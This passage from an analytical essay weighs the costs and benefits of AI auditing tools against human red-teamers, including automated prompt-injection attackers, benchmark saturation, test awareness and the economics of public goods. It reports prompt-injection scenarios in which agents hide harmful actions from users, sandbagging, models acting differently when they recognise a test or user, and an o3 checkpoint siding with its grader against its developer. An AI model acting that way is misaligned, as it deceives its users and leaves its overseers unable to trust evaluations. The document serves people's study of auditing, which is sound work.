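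The scenarios came from a three-week public competition on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents operating a computer through its screen. Each scenario fixed the user's task, where the attacker could write, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid the action from the user.

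OpenAI recreated the scenarios on its own systems. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that the team replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against the same target, GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red could test a draft on the target and revise it based on the result. Human competitors could also test drafts before submitting them, so this ability doesn't explain the whole gap.

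Still, people could do better than 13%. The competitors could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in step with attempts until the end, which suggests that more hours would have produced more successes. The 13% reflects the effort that a modest prize attracted, spread over 13 models. OpenAI also built the tool, owned the target and ran the comparison, so an outside replication would be useful.

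A cheaper tool might have achieved many of the same results. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without GPT-Red's special training. It roughly matched the human red-teamers when it had to write an attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts. In another comparison, on ten tasks that involved getting a coding agent to leak data, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. An auditor who already has access to a strong model could therefore get human-level results on this kind of test with a small F, though the expensive training matters for the hard cases.

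That training was very expensive, using about as much computing as the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to finish its recent GPT-5 models. The company calls it the largest documented safety training run. The competition's prizes, by contrast, came to about $3,000 per model, but they understate the cost of the labour. If each of the 464 participants spent two days on the competition, their time would have cost $560,000 to $1.1 million at the assumed rates, or $43,000 to $86,000 per model.

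Even at the higher figure, GPT-Red would have to replace many competitions to recover its cost through savings alone. The better reason to build it is that it finds more attacks. OpenAI also used those attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist them, so only part of the cost should be counted as auditing.

### What the 84% leaves out

GPT-Red's result covers prompt injection in scenarios that people designed. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and attempts to get models to produce prohibited content. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will keep covering images and longer conversations.

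People also still have to decide what to worry about. Everyone in the competition received the harmful goal in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that humans may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red didn't cover. The result provides little evidence on whether a tool could replace Apollo Research's investigation of models that subvert their own controls, where much of the work is deciding what subversion would look like.

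A high success rate can be misleading even about prompt injection. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes a comparison of two other automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran both against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

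The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three attacks it hadn't seen. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the version trained on RL-Hammer's. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but the tool with more successes produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers partly attribute this to repetition. An attacker that finds a successful method tends to reuse it with new wording, so thousands of successes may represent only a few faults.

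The break-even calculation therefore should not use a tool's success rate as d_t. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. An auditor needs the share of a model's serious faults that the tool would reveal, which could be much lower. Fixed test sets have a similar problem. GPT-5.6 resisted all the recorded human attacks from the competition, but GPT-Red succeeded in a few percent of its attempts on the same scenarios.

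### Using tools and experts together

Tools and experts are substitutes if a cheaper tool leads an auditor to hire fewer experts, and complements if it makes the experts' time more valuable. Red-teaming has elements of both, but people and tools find different things, so they are complements more often than a comparison like 84% to 13% suggests. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) described automated methods as good at producing many attacks but prone to repeating known strategies. People could supply more varied ideas.

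GPT-Red has improved automated red-teaming but has not replaced human testers. OpenAI's researchers can give it an attack that a person found and have it look for all the variations, which would be tedious by hand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released two months after the GPT-Red results, describes new rounds of automated red-teaming alongside internal and external jailbreak testing. Gray Swan has repeated its competition for human red-teamers several times in 2026, with OpenAI among its partners. Reflection and other frontier AI developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty with large prizes for prompt injections, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

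A tool can search 10,000 conversations for problems, more than any team could read in a reasonable time, so experts read only what it flags. The savings depend on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of the conversations contain a real problem, and the tool flags 90 of those along with 10% of the 9,900 harmless ones. The experts then have 1,080 conversations to read, of which 990 are false alarms. At an hour each, the reading takes 27 working weeks and costs $81,000 to $162,000, about as much as the follow-up in the worked example.

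If the tool flagged only 1% of the harmless conversations, the experts would have 189 to read, which would cost $14,000 to $28,000. If follow-up cost $28,000 a model, the tool in the example would become cheaper than separate audits at the 15th model instead of the 38th. It may therefore be worth spending more on F to make the tool accurate, even though this makes the tool look more expensive at first.

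Expert follow-up also looks better when the calculation includes missed faults. In the earlier case, the tool alone finds 50% of serious faults and a full hand audit finds 80%. If the tool and $150,000 of expert work together find 90%, because the experts concentrate on odd results and questions the tool can't cover, the combination costs $220,000 a model plus $100,000 in expected losses. The hand audit costs $500,000 including expected losses. The combination therefore saves $180,000 a model and becomes cheaper overall from the 17th model, whereas the tool alone never does. This saving depends on the experts finding faults the tool misses, since spending $150,000 only to confirm its findings would add very little.

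### Does a tool get cheaper with use?

Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce argues that oversight could become much cheaper as people build and use more tools for it. The model is Wright's law, which describes how solar panels and batteries became cheap: each doubling of total production cuts the cost of a unit by a roughly constant percentage. Applied to audits, the cost of the nth model would be

c_n = c₁ × n^(−b)

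where c₁ is the cost of the first model and b sets the speed of learning. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

In the worked example, the tool costs $220,000 per model, including follow-up. If that cost fell by 20% with each doubling of the number of models covered, the second model would cost $176,000, the fourth $141,000 and the eighth $113,000. The tool would then become cheaper than separate audits once it covered 17 models, instead of 38. If the cost fell by 10% per doubling, it would take 22 models.

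Steinhardt's direct evidence is Transluce's experience with Docent, its tool for analysing transcripts. Steinhardt writes that work with many users on many problems has lowered costs and improved quality, but the essay gives no figures and is a developer's account of its own product. The claim is plausible, since a team that has fixed a problem for one user doesn't have to fix it again for the next, but we can't tell from it whether costs fall by 20% or 2% with each doubling.

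Average costs would fall even without learning, because more models share the same fixed cost. In the example without follow-up, the average cost per model is $284,000 after 14 models and $149,000 after 38, although the 38th costs as much to audit as the first. Wright's law applies only if m, a or the follow-up falls as well.

There is some evidence that auditing each new model takes less time and compute as a tool is reused. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard made benchmarks much quicker to set up, although this came from one large engineering effort, not from accumulated use. OpenAI's automated red-teaming took fewer chip-hours for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6, but that count is incomplete, and OpenAI had spent more on training each successive version of GPT-Red.

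Evidence from ordinary software testing is somewhat encouraging about upkeep costs. *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* found that maintaining old test scripts cost less than writing new ones, and that frequent small repairs cost less than occasional large ones. Maintenance could still be a considerable expense.

The comparison with solar panels is weakest for the cost of running tests. A panel does the same job every year, but auditors must test more capable models, which may work longer on each task and find new ways to cheat. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models became more expensive to test even as AI prices fell, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth learning curve. Users may well learn to set up a tool and read its results more cheaply, but still pay more for each run. Anyone deciding whether to build a tool would be safer using today's running costs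 than assuming they will fall.

Steinhardt says most customers want checks for toxic language, made-up facts or compliance with rules, while demand for harder tests, such as whether an agent deceives people over a long task, is still emerging. If costs fall with use, they will fall first for the tests that already have many buyers. Steinhardt sees this as a reason to invest early in the harder tests, as happened with solar power before it could compete on price.

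## How long does an auditing tool stay useful, and on how many models?

The worked example assumed that a tool lasts two years and costs $20,000 to fit to each new model. Both assumptions may be too optimistic. Models can become too capable for a test, be trained on its answers or detect that they are being tested. The software around models also changes, and tools that read a model's internals usually need retraining for every model.

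### When models reach the top score

A test is saturated when the best models all score close to the highest mark anyone has achieved and the remaining differences could be luck. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they compared the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the random error to expect in that gap, SE:

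R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

An S near 1 means the test can no longer separate the top five models. The formula for SE uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which stops a few very large tests from dominating. On a test of 400 questions where the top five models score between 88% and 92%, SE is about 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and S is 0.84. If the fifth model scored 70%, S would be 0.03.

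By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an S of at least 0.7. The share was already 43% among benchmarks less than two years old, and 55% among those more than five years old. That difference could be chance, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the factors together. The other was size, with larger tests tending to be less saturated. Most of these benchmarks are popular tests of general ability, so they don't directly show how long a safety test stays useful, but two years looks like a generous estimate for a fixed set of questions.

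A saturated test can still serve as a minimum standard. If every current model refuses 500 requests for help with chemical weapons, running the same requests on the next model is a cheap way to check that it hasn't got worse. Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities. When a model solves every hacking challenge in the set, the auditor can't tell how much harder a challenge it could solve.

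### Leaked questions and training against the test

If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may answer them from memory. This problem, called contamination, can happen by accident. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), a post from the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, notes that even developers with policies against training on test data struggle to keep it out of their huge training sets.

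Benchmark designers can protect their benchmarks by holding some tasks back, but many don't. In a review of 17 agent benchmarks, seven had no held-out tasks and another five held out the wrong kind, according to Hugging Face. Contamination can also be hard to tell from real progress. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Some of the tasks also rejected correct solutions.

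Even if a test hasn't leaked, its results can be misleading when a developer takes it many times. Meta privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4, according to MINT Research, which publishes a digest of AI news. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error of about two points, a developer that published only the highest score would overstate its model's performance by about four points on average.

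Training against a test can also be right, as when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks. But an auditor then needs new attacks, because the old ones reveal less about the retrained model.

### When models recognise a test

When Anthropic released Petri 3.0, it wrote that models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a test. An add-on called Dish makes Petri's scenarios more realistic by using the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the scaffold that the model has in real use. This may keep Petri useful for longer, but it also raises the cost of adapting it to each model, because somebody has to obtain that model's system prompt and scaffold. An outside auditor may need to ask the developer for them. Petri 3.0 also lets users modify the auditor and the target separately, which lowers the adaptation cost.

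Realistic scenarios may not be enough if the people in them are invented. In *user awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. They gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which shows the model the email address of anyone logged in to an Anthropic account. A quarter were well-known AI figures, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

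The average effects were small. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell. When the team repeated part of the experiment with Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 became less confident, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

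Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, and a model that recognises a user doesn't necessarily recognise a test. But many alignment tests use made-up names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real people. The invented employees of AI organisations produced a smaller shift in the same direction, which suggests that auditors who log in with a work address may see slightly different behaviour from the public.

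The study also found that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect the problem. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its written reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Mentions of being in a test also fell in most model families. In one of its own audits, Anthropic drew its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being evaluated. That filter removes fewer transcripts as models stop writing that they might be in a test. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt on the problem: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

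### Keeping the software working

Even a test that models haven't outgrown needs maintenance. Whenever a test in Inspect Evals is updated, someone has to repeat the manual checks, which Abbas and colleagues describe as a substantial overhead. For agent tests, they also read the logs to see whether an agent failed because of a broken tool. On two of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs, according to Hugging Face. Tests can also pass agents that should fail. In the original version of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

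Transluce's study shows how fiddly the work can be. Its researchers started from an existing Inspect add-on that runs Claude Code automatically. When run this way, Claude Code leaves out the user's email address, which the researchers wanted to vary. They recorded an ordinary session, compared its prompt with the automated one and patched the differences. They also kept the version of Claude Code and the date it reported constant, so that others could repeat the experiment. After a few updates, though, an auditor using the same set-up would be testing software that hardly anyone still runs.

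MLCommons has one of the more thorough plans for maintaining a benchmark. Its AILuminate benchmark started with 24,000 human-written prompts, plus a reserve. MLCommons plans to measure how well each prompt still distinguishes between models, retire weak prompts, and check that the remaining set covers all 12 hazard categories. Qualified people will review cases that are hard for an AI judge to mark. MLCommons also needs agreements with developers, because sending thousands of harmful requests would otherwise trigger their abuse detection.

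This work seems to help. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons is reporting on its own product, and the scores can't be converted into years.

### Why tools that read a model's internals transfer least

A chat-based test needs little change for a new model because every chatbot accepts text. Tools that read a model's internals work on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Two models may both represent the idea of refusing a request, but if they were trained separately, each represents it with a different combination of numbers.

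The simplest such tool is a probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate, for example, whether an answer is correct. The weights don't work in another model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and lists of the same length.

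Sparse autoencoders are more ambitious and much more expensive. They break a model's activations down into a large dictionary of features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

where f(x) is the strength of each feature, σ sets weak features to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features that remain. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ until x̂ is close to x with only a few features active. Since x comes from one place in one model, a new model needs new training at every layer that the auditor wants to examine.

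*Gemma Scope* (2024), one of Google DeepMind's open collections, has more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which Google DeepMind (2024) compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

Less than 17 months later, Google DeepMind released a new collection for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

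Storage may well have cost more than computing. The first collection used about a fifth of the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations it took to train GPT-3. An H100 chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 42,000 hours for that, which would cost around $100,000 at $2.50 an hour. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, holding all 110 petabytes for the second collection would cost $2.2 million a month. Google presumably pays less than that and may not have kept everything at once, but few outside auditors could afford to do this for each new model.

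Some of this work carries over between models in the same family. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained the base models' autoencoders a little further, which was quicker than starting again. Another approach is to make a tool reusable across questions instead of models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. An auditor can ask such an oracle about many kinds of behaviour without building a probe for each.

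### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Recent work suggests that simple tools may not need rebuilding for each model. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred three kinds of tool across 110 pairs drawn from 11 models in five families. For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They then used the map to transfer the tool to the second model.

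One of the tools was a refusal direction, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests. To measure how well a tool survived the move, they calculated

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E₀ is the result with no tool, E_native the result with the target model's own tool, and E_carried the result with the imported one. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the refusal effect. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, so the imported direction worked as well as the native one. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Size hardly mattered, and a direction from a model with 1 billion parameters worked on one with 70 billion.

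The prompts used to fit the map have to resemble what the tool will read. A second tool, which picks the correct answer to a science question, recovered only 16% of its effect through the general map, even though the fitting data included 600 questions from the same benchmark. Those prompts contained only questions, while the tool reads a question followed by a possible answer. With suitable prompts, recovery rose to 88%. Armstrong and colleagues also devised a score that predicts, without labelled examples from the new model, whether a map covers what a tool needs.

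*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* instead describes each activation by its similarity to the model's activations on a shared set of reference inputs. A probe trained this way on one model's mathematics could predict whether another model's solution would be correct, scoring 78.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. An ordinary probe trained on the second model scored about the same.

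All of this could reduce a for probes, but probes were already cheap, since an auditor can rebuild a refusal direction in the new model from the same few prompts. The savings would be largest for a whole collection of autoencoders, but neither result shows that one can be moved between families. An auditor also needs access to the internals of both models, and may struggle to find suitable prompts for a behaviour that a model might hide, such as deception.

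A tool that works on only one model family may still apply to many models. Apollo Research wants outside auditors to examine checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, because signs of scheming could disappear before release. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against its developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Checkpoints from the same run probably have similar internals, so adapting a tool to each should be cheap. But they count towards the break-even number only if somebody would otherwise have audited them by hand.

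### Shared blind spots

The more models a tool covers, the more its mistakes matter. Suppose ten developers' models all have the same serious fault, and a shared tool either detects it in all ten or misses it in all ten. If the tool has an 80% chance of detecting the fault, there is a 20% chance that it goes unnoticed in every model. If ten teams instead audit the models separately, each with an independent 80% chance of finding the fault, the chance that they all miss it is about one in ten million.

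| | One shared tool | Ten independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of models with a missed fault | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that every audit misses the fault | 20% | 0.00001% |
| Chance that at least one audit misses it | 20% | 89% |

Independent audits are much better if the teams share their findings, because one of them will almost certainly find the fault and can warn the rest. If the findings stay confidential and one faulty model is enough to cause a disaster, the shared tool is safer in this example.

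Real audits are less independent than this because auditors use many of the same test sets, harnesses and AI judges. Suppose that a tenth of faults are invisible to every method in use, and that each team finds eight-ninths of the rest. Each team still finds 80% overall, but the chance that all ten miss a given fault rises to about 10%, and hiring more teams would barely reduce it.

Abbas and colleagues warn that shared collections like theirs could create "evaluation monocultures" and spread errors to everyone who uses them. A shared judge carries the same risk. MLCommons cites a finding that disagreement between evaluators over individual answers accounts for 44% to 61% of the variation in safety measurements. If everyone used the same judge, it would still make mistakes, but there would be no disagreement between judges to reveal them.

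Adding a second method with different weaknesses should help more than repeating the first. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* covers models that deliberately do badly on tests. Prompting them to do their best was unreliable, while training them on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance. That training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so it could cause false alarms. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that missed particular hidden concepts that simple probes could still find. A cheap probe may therefore be worth running alongside an oracle, even if the oracle is better on average.

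### Publishing a tool or keeping it secret

Publishing a tool lets more people use it and find its bugs, but it also lets developers train on it, which shortens the useful life of some tools more than others. A harness like Inspect loses almost no value because it contains no answers to learn, while a list of questions can lose most of its value. Petri is in between, since a developer could train on the published seeds but the auditor writes a new conversation each time.

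Keeping a test secret may help less than expected. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question. A secret test can also become too easy as models improve. Secrecy makes tests harder to share, too. Abbas and colleagues had trouble getting results on private test sets because there is no standard way to access them.

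MLCommons publishes its methods but keeps its prompts private, so outsiders can criticise how it chooses and retires prompts without seeing them. This seems a sensible compromise for test sets, and it fits the advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), that evaluators should share enough for people to understand and trust the results. But an auditor who tests a model through the developer's own service sends the developer every prompt, and has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them.

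### Testing a model without showing the developer the questions

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test in which the developer couldn't see the prompts and the evaluator couldn't see the model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate's reserve. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

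The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides first approved the code, and the hardware then confirmed that the enclave was running only that code. The model and prompts entered the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt and mark the answers.

Each side also had code that it didn't want the other to read. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, let them hide sections of code but restricted those sections to approved operations, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could therefore accept code it couldn't read, knowing that the code couldn't send AVERI's prompts to Google.

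The pilot didn't fully achieve this. MINT Research, citing the project's technical paper, reports that some of Google's code was too difficult to convert, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of it. Google's services also verified the hardware's confirmation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to run on one chip, and a larger model would need a cluster.

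Encryption added less than 5% to the amount of computing. The main expense was people's time for legal agreements and code review, which would add to the cost of each audit, at least until the parties can reuse the agreements. The secrecy should keep AILuminate's reserve prompts useful for longer, but it also makes faults harder to fix, because developers usually fix them by looking at the conversations that exposed them. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, but Google couldn't read the conversations, and the public didn't get a safety score.

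### Back to the break-even number

Shortening the tool's life and raising its adaptation cost have different effects on the worked example. The table shows how many models the tool must cover before it is cheaper than separate audits, first without expert follow-up and then with $150,000 of follow-up per model.

| | No follow-up | Per year | With follow-up | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (T = 2 years, a = $20,000) | 14 | 7 | 38 | 19 |
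| T halved to 1 year | 11 | 11 | 32 | 32 |
| a doubled to $40,000 | 15 | 7.5 | 51 | 25.5 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 42 | 42 |

Halving T lowers the total because nobody pays for a second year of upkeep, but the tool then has only one year in which to cover those models. Dividing the formula by T makes this easier to see:

N / T > (F / T + U) / (h − m − a)

The left side is the number of models per year. Halving *T* doubles *F/T*, the fixed cost per year, from $1 million to $2 million. Doubling *a* makes little difference when the tool saves $230,000 per model, but a much larger difference when follow-up has reduced the saving to $80,000.

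The same formula shows how much upkeep is worth paying for. Extending the tool's life from two years to four would cut F/T from $1 million to $500,000, which would justify spending up to $500,000 more a year on fresh prompts and repairs. That increase is twice the original upkeep budget. For tools that read a model's internals, a matters more than T. If retraining the tool costs $150,000 a model, it becomes cheaper only from the 31st model, even without follow-up. If retraining costs $250,000 a model, the tool saves nothing on any model, however long it lasts.

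## Why might a tool that saves money overall not get built?

The break-even number includes every model a tool covers, whoever owns it, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a tool normally counts only its own. In the worked example, the tool costs $3 million over two years and saves $230,000 per model. A developer with eight models to audit in that time would save $1.84 million, less than the tool costs, so it doesn't build the tool. Five such developers would save $9.2 million between them, about three times the cost, but none has a reason to build it alone.

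The economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954 when a public good is worth supplying. If people can have more or less of the good, they should keep adding to it until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is one user's benefit from an extra unit and MC is the cost of that unit. The benefits add up because everyone uses the same unit, whereas only one person can eat a slice of bread. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, gives a simpler rule for all-or-nothing purchases, such as two flatmates deciding whether to buy a car. Buying it can make both better off if the most they would pay, added together, exceeds the price. For an auditing tool, the rule is

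B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ > F + UT

where B is what each developer would save. The five developers easily meet this condition, at $9.2 million against $3 million. A developer acting alone compares only its own B with the full cost.

The first rule still matters once the tool exists, because someone has to decide how much to improve it. If a new batch of test scenarios costs $100,000 and saves each of the five developers $40,000, the group saves $200,000, but no single developer would pay for the batch.

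### Why everybody waits

In this example, two developers, A and B, have eight models each, and anyone can download the finished tool. The table shows each developer's net gain in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.34, 0.34 | −1.16, 1.84 |
| A doesn't pay | 1.84, −1.16 | 0, 0 |

A is better off not paying whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so neither pays and both miss a gain of $340,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses the same kind of table for two people and a radio station.

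A contract can solve the problem for two developers. If each promises to pay $1.5 million only if the other pays too, neither can refuse and still get the tool. The same contract is harder to enforce among five. They could agree to pay $600,000 each if all of them sign. But if one refuses, the other four still gain by going ahead at $750,000 each, so a developer may refuse because it expects the others to build the tool anyway.

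The encyclopedia entry *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) argues that a group's size strongly affects whether its members cooperate. In a small group, each member's decision visibly affects the others, so they have a reason to bargain. In a group of a million, each member gets only a millionth of the benefit of its own effort, and nobody notices who stays out. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so they are in a good position to make a deal. The public would also benefit from better audits, but it is too large a group to bargain easily.

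Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the theory. Students playing games like this typically contribute 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, and more if they can talk face to face. But their contributions fall as they repeat the game. Companies may not behave like students, but a similar decline would be a problem for a tool that needs $500,000 of upkeep every year.

Bargaining also requires the developers to know what the tool is worth to each of them, but only each developer knows how much it spends on hand audits and how many models it plans to release. If developers who benefit more have to pay more, each has a reason to understate its benefit. Hammond describes in *The Economist as Social Physician* how Samuelson recognised this problem but offered no workable solution.

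Economists have since devised ways to get honest answers, but they can be very expensive. Under the Groves–Clarke mechanism, each developer bids its benefit minus its share of the cost, and the tool goes ahead if the bids add up to at least zero. Each developer then receives a payment equal to the sum of everyone else's bids. Lying doesn't help, because a developer's bid affects only whether the tool goes ahead. With five developers, each honest bid is $1.24 million and each payment is $4.96 million. Someone would have to provide $24.8 million in total to decide whether to build a $3 million tool.

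### When one developer is big enough

A developer with 16 models would save $3.68 million, so it builds the tool alone and gains $680,000 after paying for it. If it publishes the tool, each developer with eight models saves $1.84 million without sharing the expense, and so gains more than the developer that built it. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and notes that it also happens in military alliances.

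The tool now exists, but it may be worse than the group would want. Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 and saves $5,000 per model. It would save $280,000 across all six developers' 56 models, but the large developer would save only $80,000 on its own 16, so it doesn't pay for the improvement. It also has little reason to make the tool easy to adapt to other companies' models.

A developer may also undercount the harm that a tool prevents. In an earlier example, a tool that found 90% of serious faults instead of 80% prevented $100,000 of expected losses per model. If nine-tenths of those losses would fall on users and other outsiders, a developer that counts only its own losses values the improvement at $10,000 per model.

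### What to charge

An independent organisation could build the tool and charge for it. In the example, adapting and running the tool costs $70,000 per model. If the seller charges only that, it never recovers any of the $3 million it spent building the tool. To break even over 40 models, it has to charge $145,000 per model, which is still less than half the $300,000 a developer would otherwise spend on a hand audit.

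But a university lab with $100,000 for an audit could afford only the first price. The audit doesn't happen, even though it would have been worth more to the lab than it would have cost. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the general principle that once a public good exists, excluding anyone is inefficient, because another user costs nothing extra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that if the price is zero, generally nobody will supply the good.

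The seller could charge the lab $70,000 and developers more, but only up to a point. A developer with eight models will go back to hand audits if the markup exceeds $230,000 per model. A developer with 16 models will build its own tool if the markup exceeds $187,500 per model, or $3 million in total.

A subscription charges for the fixed cost separately from each audit. Five developers paying $300,000 a year would cover the $3 million fixed cost in two years. Each would pay only another $70,000 per model audited, so it would have little reason to skimp on audits. The subscription is worthwhile for a developer that audits at least two models a year, but one that audits a single model would need a discount.

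A membership club can raise the same money, with members jointly owning the tool and deciding how to develop it. Joint control may make developers more willing to pay, but it also lets the companies being tested decide what the test should look for. Clubs can attract members with benefits that outsiders don't get, which Olson calls selective incentives. His example is professional associations, which offer their members publications, insurance and certification. A club for an auditing tool could offer training and technical support.

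A developer could even give the tool away and charge only for extras, such as hosted runs. British lighthouses in the eighteenth century often worked in a similar way. Any ship could use the light, but shipowners paid for it through dues at the ports. However, a rival could sell hosted runs of the same tool without paying to maintain it, and so take business from the organisation that does.

Grants avoid the pricing problem because the tool's users don't have to repay the fixed cost. But the funder has to judge in advance which tools are worth building, and a grant for the $2 million construction cost doesn't cover upkeep. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for independent AI assessments as unpredictable and insufficient. Government grants could discourage private contributions. Studies of public radio found that each government dollar reduced them by only 12 to 19 cents, but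 AI companies may be less willing to give than radio listeners.

With a prize, the sponsor pays only for a tool that works and doesn't have to choose a team in advance. But the teams have to raise the money up front. If three equally good teams each spend $2 million, the prize has to be at least $6 million for them to break even on average. The winner also has no reason to maintain the tool unless the sponsor holds back part of the prize. Prizes are better suited to work that is cheap to attempt, such as writing individual attacks, as in the Gray Swan competition.

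### Open and closed tools

Subscriptions and clubs need a way to exclude people who don't pay. That is impossible with an open tool such as Inspect or Petri, but easy with a tool that runs only on its owner's computers. Economists call a closed tool like this a club good, because the owner can keep people out even though one person's use leaves no less for others. An ordinary business can therefore sell it. The same software stops being a club good if its owner publishes the code.

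Published test questions are much harder to classify as a public good than a harness is. Anyone can use them, but developers can train on them, which makes them less useful as tests, much as fishing depletes a shared stock.

Even when the tool is closed, its results can be a public good, because customers, journalists and regulators can all read a published audit without paying for it. The seller can charge the developer but not these readers, so it has a reason to build what the developer wants to buy. That may be a tool that finds faults privately, or one that makes the developer's models look safe.

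### Reasons to hide a tool and reasons to share it

Even if a better auditing tool would save money overall, a developer may be reluctant to pay for it because it could reveal problems with the developer's own models.

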